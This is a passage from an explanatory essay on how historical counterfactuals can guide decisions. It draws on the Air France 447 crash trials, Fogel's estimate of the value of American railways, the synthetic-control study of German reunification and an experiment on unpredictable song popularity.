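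Aviation is so favourable that the BEA could even answer a counterfactual about the crash. Engineers ran a computer model of the aircraft without the co-pilot's inputs, and the simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude. The model is valid only for conditions in which test pilots have flown the aircraft, so the simulation stops after 54 seconds, around the time the real aircraft left those conditions. No one has a comparably reliable model of a foreign government.

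### When there are only a dozen cases

Dawid's approach needs data on enough similar cases, which don't exist for rare events. As Tetlock remarked at the seminar, the law of large numbers is little help in most policy debates.

Suppose an official wants to know how often threats deter invasions and has records of a dozen past crises. In a drug trial, a nurse can see whether each patient recovered, but the official can't see whether a threat deterred an invasion. If a government made a threat and no invasion followed, deterrence succeeded only if the adversary would otherwise have invaded. The success rate, which looks like general causal knowledge, is therefore a tally of a dozen historical counterfactuals.

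A follower of Dawid could reply that the official should record only threats and invasions, not "success", and compare crises in which governments made threats with those in which they didn't. This avoids counterfactuals but has the same problem as the aspirin survey. Governments make threats when they expect trouble, so the crises with threats were probably already more dangerous. A statistician might be able to correct for this with thousands of crises, but with only a dozen, someone has to make the kind of single-case judgement the comparison was meant to avoid, namely how likely an invasion would have been in each crisis without the threat. This seems to me the best argument for keeping historical counterfactuals, and it is stronger for rarer events.

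Even the decision about the probes relied partly on a single case. The thirteen other aircraft had all recovered, and before the crash European regulators had looked at icing incidents and chosen not to make new probes compulsory. The fear that a blocked probe could contribute to a disaster came largely from flight 447. Regulators had to think it a serious possibility that better probes would have prevented the crash, but they didn't need to know it.

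A single case also matters when the same patient comes back. Suppose the woman who recovered with the drug falls ill again, would respond exactly as before, and dislikes the side effects. The trial results fit two different groups of patients. In group 1, 40 of the 50 people who recovered with the drug would have recovered anyway, so she has an 80% chance of recovering without it and might reasonably skip it. In group 2, none would have, so she should take it. The machine's two models differ in the same way if the coin stays as it fell for another round.

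Dawid could rightly answer that this is still forecasting, since doctors could find people who had recovered once with the drug, wait for them to fall ill again, and withhold it from half of them at random. That would work for patients, but Britain could not run such a trial on Hitler, whom it still faced after Munich. In the winter of 1938, a judgement about how he would have responded to a refusal at Munich was also evidence about how he would respond to a later one.

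### Blame, credit and money

Some decisions are about the past. A court must decide whether Lipitor harmed Juanita before awarding her damages, even if it can accurately predict how the drug will affect other women.

Air France replaced its older probes within ten days of the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, but the argument over blame has lasted more than seventeen years. To prove manslaughter, prosecutors had to show that Airbus and Air France were negligent and how their negligence caused the crash, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over Atlantic crash* (2026). In 2023 a Paris court found that the companies had made errors but acquitted them because it saw "no indisputable link of causality", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). An appeal court convicted both in May 2026. The Standard's *Air France,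 Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports the presiding judge's historical counterfactual that the companies could have avoided the crash if they had grasped how serious the fault was. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court.

The two courts disagreed partly about what counts as a cause, which more engineering evidence would not settle. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, the appeal judges held that a fault that contributes to an accident can be enough for a conviction even if it was not the only cause.

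Sometimes a court must choose which imaginary world to compare with the real one. American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs the companies caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. Dawid and Musio point out that if the companies had been honest, more people would have given up smoking and lived longer, and their medical care might have cost the states more. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people living exactly as long as they did, but in better health. Dawid and Musio call the choice of what to hold fixed a matter of imagination rather than science.

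Funding decisions involve questions about both the future and the past. A foundation considering a second grant to a campaign group cares about what the group will do next, which is a question about the effects of a cause. But if the group has won only one campaign, the main evidence of its ability is the claim that the campaign would have failed without it. If the foundation has promised to pay for results, it also has to decide who produced them.

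### When the past is a good enough guide

According to Dawid and Musio, Juanita must be similar enough to the people in the data for their probabilities to apply to her, a condition they call exchangeability. The same condition applies when we use a past case to guide a present choice. The two cases need to match only in whatever changes how the cause works. An A330 in a different airline's colours is a good guide to flight 447, as long as it also meets ice crystals.

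**Conditions can change.** Even well-tested physics can be a poor guide to conditions that nobody has tested. The pitot probes had passed their certification tests, but *Pitot probe design specifications*, from Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, records that meeting the specifications was not enough to prevent ice from blocking the probes in some conditions. The BEA found that most of the speed losses it examined happened outside the conditions that the certification rules covered.

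**People can learn from the first case.** In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable speed readings, including flight at high altitude and the approach to a stall. A crew that lost its speed readings the following year was better prepared than the crew of flight 447, so it was in less danger than the earlier accident would suggest. Political adversaries also learn, as Hitler did from the Rhineland. Leaders now know the story of Munich, so a concession today may not send the same message as Chamberlain's, and an adversary may exploit a government's fear of looking like Chamberlain.

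Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had not been president. The Soviet Union can't collapse a second time, so an answer is useful for policy only if it supports a broader claim, such as that an arms race can exhaust a weaker economy. That claim covers countries that differ from the Soviet Union in many ways, so evidence for it has to come from those countries as well. The more of that evidence there is, the less the Soviet case matters.

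### A decision with numbers

Suppose a policy costs 3 and averts a loss of 10 if it works. It is worth adopting if its chance of working is above 30%, since 30% of 10 is 3. A government tried a similar policy once, and things went well.

Let c be the probability that the earlier policy made the difference, and t the probability that the mechanism still holds today if it did then. The chance that both are true is ct. If either is false, assume that the policy still has a 10% chance of working for some other reason. Its overall chance of success is then

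ct + 0.1(1 − ct).

| | t = 0.1 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 0** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **c = 0.5** | 14.5% | 28% | 46% |
| **c = 0.6** | 15.4% | 31.6% | 53.2% |
| **c = 1** | 19% | 46% | 82% |

When t is 0.4, raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the chance of success from 28% to 31.6%, which is enough that the government should adopt the policy instead of rejecting it. When t is 0.1, the chance of success is only 19% even if the policy certainly worked last time, so no historical finding about c would justify adopting it. When t is 0.8, the government should adopt the policy whether c is 0.5 or 0.6, and should reject it only if c is below about 0.28.

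Before anyone argues about the past, the government can therefore check whether its choice changes between the highest and lowest values of c that a well-informed person would defend. If it doesn't, the government can decide without settling the argument, though it may still interest historians.

The same calculation gives the value of knowing whether the earlier policy made the difference. With t at 0.4 and c at 0.5, the government does nothing without this knowledge, and gains nothing. If historians could settle the question for certain, there would be a 50% chance of learning that the policy did make the difference. Adopting the policy now would then have a 46% chance of averting a loss of 10, which is an expected gain of 4.6 for a cost of 3. A 50% chance of that net gain of 1.6 is worth 0.8, so the government should pay at most 0.8 for the research. With t at 0.1, it should pay nothing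 for the research.

The stakes matter as much as the probabilities. If the policy still costs 3 but would avert a loss of 100, it is worth adopting whenever the chance of averting that loss is above 3%, so the 10% background chance is enough even if c is zero. The same reasoning applied to replacing the probes. The parts cost little compared with the loss of an airliner and everyone aboard, so Airbus had no reason to wait for the flight recorders.

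The formula can mislead when something else would have produced the same outcome. If a man wears a belt and braces, his belt makes no difference to whether his trousers stay up, so c is zero, but the belt may work tomorrow without the braces. A policy that made no difference last time because a second safeguard was in place may likewise be effective now if that safeguard is gone. In that case the government should ask what would have happened with the policy but without the safeguard, which is also a historical counterfactual, but with a different antecedent.

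Historical evidence will rarely be good enough to tell a c of 0.5 from a c of 0.6. But c and t count equally in the formula, so raising t from 0.4 to 0.48 would also change the decision. Since t is partly about the present, a government can collect evidence on it, such as what today's adversary wants and what forces it has.

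## What separates a defensible counterfactual from a story?

Many historians would refuse to estimate the chance that a past policy changed the outcome. E. H. Carr dismissed such questions as parlour games. In 1978 E. P. Thompson coined a mock-German word for the answers, *Geschichtswissenschlopff*, which he glossed as "unhistorical shit". Richard Evans, a historian of Nazi Germany, wrote a book against counterfactuals, *Altered Pasts*. In *What If Counterfactuals Never Existed?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Evans's verdict that they "aren't any real use at all" for understanding the past.

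Their main complaint is about evidence. Historians have rules for weighing documents and testimony, and Evans says they have little or nothing to apply those rules to when an event never happened. For example, Niall Ferguson has suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, even for a few weeks, Europe could have turned into something like today's European Union. Evans replies that there is no evidence that Germany would have had more modest aims with Britain out of the war.

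The starting point can also be arbitrary, because the author picks it from countless moments when something could have gone differently. Evans complains that authors tend to pick a decision by a powerful man, and so credit him with the ability to overturn massive historical forces. The Guardian reports that Evans calls this "intellectual atavism", a return to history as the deeds of great men.

Counterfactuals can also be wishful thinking. In 1836 an admirer of Napoleon published a history in which his hero conquers China, Japan and the United States. In 1857 the philosopher Charles Renouvier, who disliked the Catholic Church, imagined a free and peaceful Europe in which Catholicism had never gained much influence. Serious historians can do the same less openly, through the counterfactuals of convenience that Levy warns about.

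### Every cause implies a counterfactual

The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that historians must construct unreal sequences of events to find the causes of real ones. The economic historian Robert Fogel, quoted by History Cooperative, said that everyone who writes about the causes of the American Civil War assumes something about what would otherwise have happened to slavery. In 1991 the political scientist James Fearon argued that when people disagree about which of two causes mattered more, they are disagreeing about which counterfactual is more plausible.

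Evans doesn't avoid counterfactuals either. As Sunstein points out, he calls the storm troopers' growing violence the "key factor" in the Nazis' rise, which suggests that without it they might not have come to power. Evans also says that historians like to pile up causes until an event is overdetermined, but to call an event overdetermined is to make the counterfactual claim that if one cause had been missing, the others would still have produced it.

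Levy allows one exception, for claims only that x was enough to produce y. Such a claim implies nothing about what would have happened without x, because something else might have produced y. But historians usually want to claim more.

These replies show that historians need counterfactuals, but not that any particular one is right, and they justify much more limited claims than Ferguson or Renouvier made. If the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo caused the First World War, then without it there would have been no war in August 1914, but nothing follows about Europe in 1960. Fearon suggests that we can sometimes show that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, even when we can't say what would have happened instead.

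The complaint about evidence still holds against longer stories. The historian Geoffrey Parker has given two accounts of what would have followed if the Spanish Armada had landed its army in England in 1588. In one, Philip II conquers the country, restores Catholicism and eventually establishes Spanish rule in North America. In the other, which he wrote with Colin Martin, Spain conquers England but soon loses it, because Philip's less capable son cannot hold the overextended empire together. Parker had good evidence that the landing nearly happened, but no document could show which account of the following decades is right.

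Unfortunately, a government can't always make do with the shortest counterfactual. Preventing one war is no gain if a worse one follows.

### Six criteria

In the 1996 collection *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin proposed six criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones.

A historian should first state exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. Levy shows that "Without the assassination there would have been no war" is not clear enough. The assassin, Gavrilo Princip, might have missed, or killed only the archduke's wife, or never made an attempt, and Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently in each case. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it could mean no war that summer or for several years.

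The next criterion is logical consistency, which philosophers call cotenability. The reasons for expecting the consequent must be compatible with the antecedent. Lebow imagines that Nixon had won the 1960 presidential election, which he narrowly lost. Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, so it seems reasonable to think he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But a more hawkish president might also have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to. Nixon's hawkishness is therefore a reason to expect the air strike, but also a reason to doubt that the missiles would have been there.

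A counterfactual can be consistent even if its antecedent could not have come about naturally. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), the philosopher Virmajoki describes a culture of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. The doubling rule makes 8,000 impossible at that hour, but we can set the number to 8,000, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and use the same rule to work out what would have come next.

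Historians should also change as few known facts as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule. At Sarajevo, a first attack on the archduke had failed earlier that day, and his car later stopped in front of Princip only because the cars ahead had taken a wrong turn and needed to back up. One better-informed driver would have been enough to save him. By contrast, a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would require decades of different Russian history. So much else would have changed that, as Levy says, nobody could credit democracy in particular with preventing the Cold War.

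The rule limits the size of the change but not of its effects. Levy adds that the best antecedents were more likely beforehand than what really happened, and he thinks the plot against the archduke was more likely to fail than to succeed. Ferguson prefers a stricter rule, under which historians may consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. Lebow objects that this excludes every accident, illness and change in the weather. It would exclude the wrong turn at Sarajevo, because nobody there deliberated over it.

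The fourth criterion, fit with theory, concerns the link between antecedent and consequent. Ferguson has argued that a larger German army might have prevented the First World War. In his view, Germany's leaders gambled on war in 1914 because they feared that their neighbours were overtaking them, so with a larger army they would have felt safer and acted with more restraint. Lebow finds no grounds for expecting restraint. With more soldiers, they might have been more confident of winning and keener to fight, and France and Russia might have enlarged their own armies in response. A good theory of how states react to military strength would help to settle this, but scholars don't agree on one.

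The link should also fit statistical regularities, where there are any. In American football, analysts can estimate each team's chance of winning at every point in a game, so a fan who says that one dropped pass lost the team the game can check the claim against these estimates. Historians occasionally have similar data. Lebow describes how Jay Winter used pre-war life insurance records to estimate how many British people of each age would have died between 1914 and 1918 without the war, which he could then compare with the number who did die. Diplomatic historians have much less to work with. Even the well-known finding that democracies rarely fight each other has critics, who question its samples and definitions and ask whether something else explains the pattern.

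Finally, the general claim behind a counterfactual should have further testable implications. This requirement is meant to exclude generalisations that are true by accident. For example, Virmajoki owns only Adidas shirts, but it doesn't follow that if someone had given him a shirt from a Nike store, it would have been an Adidas shirt.

Frank Harvey's study of the Iraq War, which Levy discusses, shows how useful this criterion can be. Many people believe that the United States would not have invaded Iraq in 2003 if Al Gore had been president. If George W. Bush's personal beliefs made the difference, Gore and his likely advisers should have held different ones. Harvey examined what they believed, along with public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars contest his conclusion. Few people had thought the beliefs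 of Gore's advisers were relevant to explaining Bush's war until someone asked the counterfactual question. This partly answers Evans, because the question led to evidence in places where historians of the actual decision had no reason to look.

Virmajoki doubts, however, that testing will settle much. A prediction might fail because the general claim is wrong or because some other assumption is, and people have to make decisions before the results come in. He would rather map the different histories that rival theories imply. That is more honest than choosing a favourite, but a government that has to act still needs to know how much weight to give each history.

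### The American economy without railways

Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is probably the most famous attempt to quantify a historical counterfactual. Earlier writers had called the railways decisive for American growth, partly because they were everywhere. Fogel saw that widespread use didn't prove a large benefit. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would still have taken all the traffic, but the country would have gained very little from them.

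He measured the gain by what he called the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines this as the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without the innovation. For freight in 1890, it is

social saving = (cost per unit without railways − cost per unit with railways) × quantity shipped.

If a million people each buy something for $8 that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

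The result depends heavily on what replaces the railways. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have been more than a third of national income. With canals as the alternative, the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was only about 1% of national income.

Wagons mattered more for shipping within a region, because farmers had to get their crops to the water. According to National Review, Fogel calculated that farming would have been worthwhile only within about 40 miles of a navigable waterway, an area that included 76% of the farmland of the time. In one estimate, he calculated the cost of moving the same shipments without railways, even from farms that could never have afforded the wagons. In the other, he assumed that people would adapt by abandoning some of those farms, improving roads and digging 37 new canals totalling 5,000 miles. He planned these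 canals from detailed maps, as an engineer would, and checked the gradients along each route. With these changes, the saving from railways on shipping farm goods within regions could be as low as 0.8% of gross national product.

He then extended the first kind of estimate to all freight, but not to passengers, and found that the railways were worth at most 4.7% of gross national product in 1890. An economy growing by 4% a year would make up a loss of that size in about fifteen months.

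The study is very clear. Fogel specifies the year, the goods and the routes, so a critic can dispute any part of the calculation. The study also uses far more data than most historical counterfactuals. When Fogel later set out the algebra, he needed more than 50 quantities. Evans seems to respect the work, but he says Fogel isn't really asking a what-if question, because he proposes no real alternative to what happened.

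One of Fogel's supporting arguments is logically inconsistent. He suggested that without railways, Americans would have had a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected in 1978 that a society with the technology to build cars decades early could also have built railways. Levy notes that laws or political pressure might have blocked railways but not cars, though Fogel would then have had to include this in the antecedent. Fogel's 4.7% estimate doesn't depend on early cars, since he calculated it from the costs of boats and wagons.

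Elster's other objection, which is harder to answer, concerns the branching point, the moment when the imagined history departs from the actual one. No small change could have removed the railways from the United States in 1890. In a passage quoted by nLab's *Linear logic, Mozilla Rust?*, Weinryb explains that Fogel should have started around 1830, when railways first came to the United States, and followed the alternative history for sixty years. He calls this "a huge task". People would have settled in different places and built different factories, so the freight of 1890 would have differed from the freight Fogel priced. Fogel's new canals would have taken years to dig, so he changes the earlier history for the canals but keeps it for the freight.

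There is also a philosophical case for going back that far. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, argues that counterfactuals help us reason about what is probable in a situation where the antecedent is still as unsettled as possible. Whether the United States would become a country of railways was unsettled in 1830 but settled by 1890. *III. Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), a reply to Elster, finds that economic historians have little disagreement in principle with his general point. But nobody knows how to calculate freight rates for a country that has had no railways for sixty years.

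Gaps in Fogel's economic theory push his estimate of the railways' value in both directions. Leunig explains that the method assumes people would have shipped just as much at the higher price they would have faced without railways, which overstates the railways' value. Fogel later accepted this criticism, and a more realistic assumption cuts his figure for farm goods by 28%. The method also understates their value by leaving out any industry that became more efficient because railways allowed it to grow. Leunig's example is the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and which could hardly have served the whole country by canal boat. The economist Paul David thought such effects might make the true benefit ten times as large, though he gave no examples.

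Fogel's explanation also has an implication that others could test. If the railways added little because waterways were a good substitute, the most valuable lines should have been those in places without waterways. Albert Fishlow found this pattern in American railways before the Civil War. The most valuable lines were those that replaced wagons, while the busy trunk lines accounted for only 8% of the total saving.

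The American think tank ITIF (2020) reports a later estimate that GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railways, about five times Fogel's upper limit. The difference comes largely from manufacturing, which expanded as railways spread. Fogel did achieve his main aim, which was to refute the inference from "railways were everywhere" to "growth was impossible without them". But even with excellent data and sixty years of argument, the size of the effect still depends on which indirect benefits economists count, so historians of diplomacy have no reason to expect more precise answers.

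### Changes that could never have happened

Elster assumes that a counterfactual should describe a possible history, but Lebow thinks this is only sometimes necessary. He distinguishes plausible-world counterfactuals, such as the archduke's survival, from what Fearon calls miracle counterfactuals, which nobody could believe in. One example is that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. This is meant to make people ask whether NATO was slow to intervene because many of the victims were Muslims. Epidemiologists similarly give a virus an unrealistic infection rate in a model to see which treatments or habits would matter most.

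Fogel's study makes more sense as a miracle counterfactual. To ask what the United States would have been like without railways, he needs a branching point in 1830. But if he is testing the theory that railways were indispensable to growth, he can remove them from 1890 by magic and see how much the remaining transport could have done. The result is evidence about the theory, but it doesn't describe a country that could have existed.

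Even a counterfactual that starts with an impossible change must follow the consequences of that change consistently. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that the superpowers would have avoided war without nuclear weapons, because they were content with the status quo and remembered the Second World War. He goes through the Cold War as it actually happened, including the Cuban missile crisis, and asks whether the outcomes would have been different. But as Lebow points out, Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles with conventional warheads to Cuba, since they could not have deterred an American invasion and might have provoked one. Mueller therefore can't remove nuclear weapons and still assume that the crisis would have happened.

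Lebow also finds many of the usual criteria too restrictive, even for plausible counterfactuals. International relations has no generally accepted theories, so strictly requiring counterfactuals to fit theory would rule out almost all of them. During the Cold War, some experts on the Soviet Union theorized that it was expansionist and others that it was defensive, and neither group stated its theory in a form that evidence could refute.

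He also sees a conflict between the criteria. Most theories of international relations are about large structures, such as democracy or the balance of power, and changing one means rewriting a great deal of history. The small changes that the minimal-rewrite rule favours, such as an illness or a wrong turn, are random events that no theory of politics covers. This is a good objection to Elster and others who want to derive the antecedent from a theory. It has less force against the fourth criterion as Tetlock and Belkin word it, because that applies to the link between antecedent and consequent. We can reason about how Austria-Hungary would have behaved if the archduke had lived without having a theory of wrong turns.

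Lebow's own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity, consistency and minimal change, but asks historians only to declare the theories and findings they rely on. He also wants them to consider what else the antecedent would have required and changed, as with Nixon and the Bay of Pigs. He accepts that such criteria can weed out poor counterfactuals but can't prove that a good one is true.

### Long chains and other routes

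A counterfactual can be implausible even if every step in it is plausible. Lebow gives a deliberately far-fetched example in which Mozart lives to 65. He develops a new style, other artists take it up, Romanticism never becomes dominant, nationalism is weaker as a result, and there are no world wars and no Holocaust. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, the chance of all five happening is about 3%.

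In the argument from the 1930s, three steps at 80% each came to about 51%, and five such steps would come to about 33%. Each 80% again assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which matters when the steps have a common cause. If four of the five depend on whether a dictator was afraid of war, then once the first has happened, he probably was afraid, and the other three may be almost certain. Someone who judged each step separately and multiplied the results would get too low a figure.

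The 33% is the chance of reaching the result by this particular route. It is the chance of the result itself only if no other route leads there. If, whenever the chain breaks, there is a 50% chance that something else produces the same result, the total is 33% plus half of the remaining 67%, or about 66%.

Historians call a result contingent if small changes would have altered it, and convergent if many different paths lead to it. The American escalation in Vietnam may have been convergent. A Viet Cong attack on an American base at Pleiku triggered it in 1965, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. If he was right, the same war would probably have happened without that attack.

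A counterfactual can also be undermined if other routes lead to the same outcome. Lebow has argued that if the archduke had survived, the growth of Russian power would have forced Germany by 1917 to adopt a more defensive war plan, making a great war much less likely. Levy replies that Germany's leaders could have seen this coming and would then have had a strong motive to start a war before it was too late, as many historians think they did in 1914.

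As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that Europe would have faced five more crises after a peaceful summer in 1914, each with an 80% chance of passing without a general war. Lasting peace would have required all five to pass this way, and the chance of that is again 33%. A great war would then have been twice as likely as lasting peace, even if the assassination did cause the war that broke out in 1914.

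A low probability for one alternative does not make the actual course of events inevitable. In 1900, the real twentieth century would also have looked like a long chain of unlikely steps. Lebow therefore asks historians to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a set of worlds with something in common, or only a world different from ours. If Mozart had lived to 65, the world today might well be very different, but any particular description of it is almost certainly wrong. Most decisions depend on a set of worlds. A minister who wants to avoid a major war needs some idea of how many alternatives led to peace and how many still ended in war, not the exact sequence of events that would have prevented the last one.

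## What can stand in for the world that was not observed?

Nobody can see how a city would have fared without some event, but researchers can sometimes look at a similar city that the event missed. In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to leave could do so from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 went to the United States within months, and roughly half of them settled in Miami. To find out how this affected people who already worked there, the economist David Card compared unemployment in Miami with unemployment in four other American cities. He found almost no effect. Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. Castro's decision had nothing to do with the job market in Miami, so it divided the cities almost at random.

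Card and Alan Krueger used the same idea to study New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, with neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not raise its minimum wage, as the comparison. The average fast-food restaurant in their New Jersey sample went from 20.4 full-time-equivalent workers to 21.0, while the average in Pennsylvania fell from 23.3 to 21.2. If New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have shrunk as much as Pennsylvania's did, they would have ended with about 18.3 workers, so the higher wage appears to have added nearly three. Nobody observed New Jersey without the increase, so this estimate depends on Pennsylvania being a good stand-in, which it is only if nothing else made employment change differently in the two states that year.

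Alberto Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, points out that researchers often choose which places to compare informally, because they seem alike. This lets researchers choose the comparison that gives the answer they want. A whole country may also have no single good match.

### A West Germany built from other countries

On 3 October 1990 West Germany reunified with East Germany, where income per head was about a third as high. No single country resembles West Germany closely enough to show how its economy would have done without reunification. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2015) therefore combines several countries into a "synthetic" West Germany and compares the real one with it.

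Abadie and colleagues first had to decide which countries could go into the mixture. A country qualifies only if it is broadly similar to the one being studied, the event did not affect it, and nothing else drastic happened to it in the same years. They chose sixteen other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They explain some of the omissions in their 2011 draft. Luxembourg and Iceland were too small and unusual, and Turkey was much poorer. Finland and Sweden had financial crises in the early 1990s, and Ireland had a boom.

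Then they gave each country a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to one. A computer searches for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ<sub>h</sub> v<sub>h</sub> (X<sub>h1</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>X<sub>hj</sub>)²

Here X<sub>h1</sub> is West Germany's value for characteristic h before reunification, such as its inflation rate, and X<sub>hj</sub> is the value for country j. The weight on country j is w<sub>j</sub>, and v<sub>h</sub> is larger for characteristics that predict income better. The search produced a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, with nothing from the other eleven countries. Ordinary regression also gives each country an implicit weight, but it gave Greece a weight of −0.09, so higher income in Greece would lower the estimate for West Germany.

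The mixture resembles West Germany much more than the average of the sixteen countries does. The figures come from the *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* by Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2025), which corrects the last column.

| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Average of the sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head ($) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Inflation (%) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
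| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 44.4 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Investment rate (%) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 |
| Industry's share of output (%) | 34.5 | 34.4 | 34.2 |

More importantly, income per head in the mixture closely followed West Germany's from 1960 to 1990. A match over two or three years could be luck, but if the two differed in some important way that nobody had measured, their incomes would probably have diverged at some point in thirty years.

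The estimated effect in year t is then West Germany's actual income minus the mixture's, Y<sub>1t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>jt</sub>. The two hardly differed for the first two years. From 1992 West Germany fell behind, and by 2003 the synthetic country was about 12% richer per head than the real one. The study stops in 2003 because a mixture chosen to match the past becomes less reliable over time.

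A gap could also appear because the method is bad at predicting. To check this, Abadie and colleagues pretended that reunification had happened in 1975, and found that no gap opened after that date. They also pretended that it had happened in each of the other sixteen countries. Some of those countries had large gaps after 1990, but several had large gaps before 1990 too, because no mixture of other countries fitted them. Switzerland, for example, was the richest country for most of the period, and no average of poorer countries can reproduce it. Abadie and colleagues therefore divided the typical size of each country's gap after 1990 by its typical size before. West Germany had the highest ratio of the seventeen. A country picked at random would come first one time in seventeen, or about 6% of the time. That is the strongest result the test can give with seventeen countries, however large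 the effect of reunification.

### How much of the 12% survives criticism

Joseph Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, found that the original study had reported its figures as inflation-adjusted 2002 dollars when they were not adjusted for inflation. Abadie and colleagues accept this in their *Erratum* (2025), and note that the percentage effects stay the same if one price index is applied to both the real and the synthetic country. West Germany still ranks first after that adjustment.

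Francis has a more serious complaint about prices. To compare incomes across countries, statisticians must value everything at one year's prices, and the choice of year changes how fast each country seems to have grown. He reran the study with every year from 1960 to 2003 as the base, and the result was significant at the 10% level in only 8 of the 44 versions. To reach that level, West Germany's gap had to be the most unusual of the seventeen countries', because second place would give 2/17, or about 12%. In the other 36 versions, some other country had a gap at least as unusual as West Germany's.

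He also thinks that leaving out countries that did badly in the 1990s may have exaggerated the loss. The 2011 draft partly answers this by noting that Finland, Sweden and Ireland would have received no weight in the mixture anyway. Including them would therefore not have changed the size of the estimate, but it could have changed the ranking, because Finland's crash could have produced a bigger gap than reunification did and put West Germany second.

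Other checks have given the main result more support. *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited* (2018) found that changing the software or the order of the variables hardly affected it, though several of the supporting checks changed substantially. In *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, Mendez put a 99% uncertainty range around the mixture's path, and West Germany's income fell below that range in 7 of 13 years. Reunification probably made West Germans poorer than they would have been, but the 12% estimate is much less certain.

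It is also unclear which alternative history the mixture represents. Neither Austria nor Japan had a much poorer half of its own nation collapsing next door. If the two German states had stayed separate after the Berlin Wall opened, many East Germans would probably have moved west anyway, and the West German government might have paid a lot to keep them at home. The 12% figure compares reunification with a world in which West Germany faces neither the migration nor the spending. A West German chancellor could not have chosen that world in 1990, because refusing reunification would not have closed the border again.

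### Events that leave nobody out

Synthetic control needs places that the event did not affect. Even in the German study, it is doubtful that Austria qualifies, because it trades heavily with Germany. If reunification hurt Austria, the mixture's income is too low and the study understates the loss, while if Austria gained, the study overstates it.

Some events leave no place unaffected. Fogel could not have estimated the value of American railways this way, because every comparable economy in 1890 had railways too. Neutral countries in the First World War lost trade, sold supplies to the armies and took in refugees. Nuclear weapons also affect countries that don't have them.

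Researchers can sometimes compare places that an event affected a lot with places that it affected a little, but this comparison leaves out any effect that all the places share. Suppose a new technology raises growth by two percentage points everywhere and by one more point in the countries that adopt it early. Comparing early and late adopters would give an estimate of one point, although the true effect on early adopters is three. If the shared effect were instead a loss of two points, the estimate would still be a gain of one.

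Diplomatic crises pose a further problem because general wars are rare. The German study had thirty years of income figures to match, but a yearly record of whether a general war broke out would be nearly all "no". Almost any mixture of peaceful countries would match that record perfectly, and we would learn nothing about Munich from the match.

### The same songs in eight worlds

When there is no outside case to compare with, researchers may still be able to run a smaller process several times and measure how much the results vary. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with pop music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

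Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of people. In a first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In a second experiment, they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which made it easier to choose what others had chosen.

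Salganik and colleagues measured how unpredictable a song's success was by averaging the difference in its share of downloads over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. Two random groups would differ a little even if nobody copied anyone, so the researchers also split the visitors who had chosen independently into two random halves, a thousand times, and measured the differences between the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and by a wider margin in the second experiment.

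Quality still had some effect on a song's success. Songs that did best among the independent visitors rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another.

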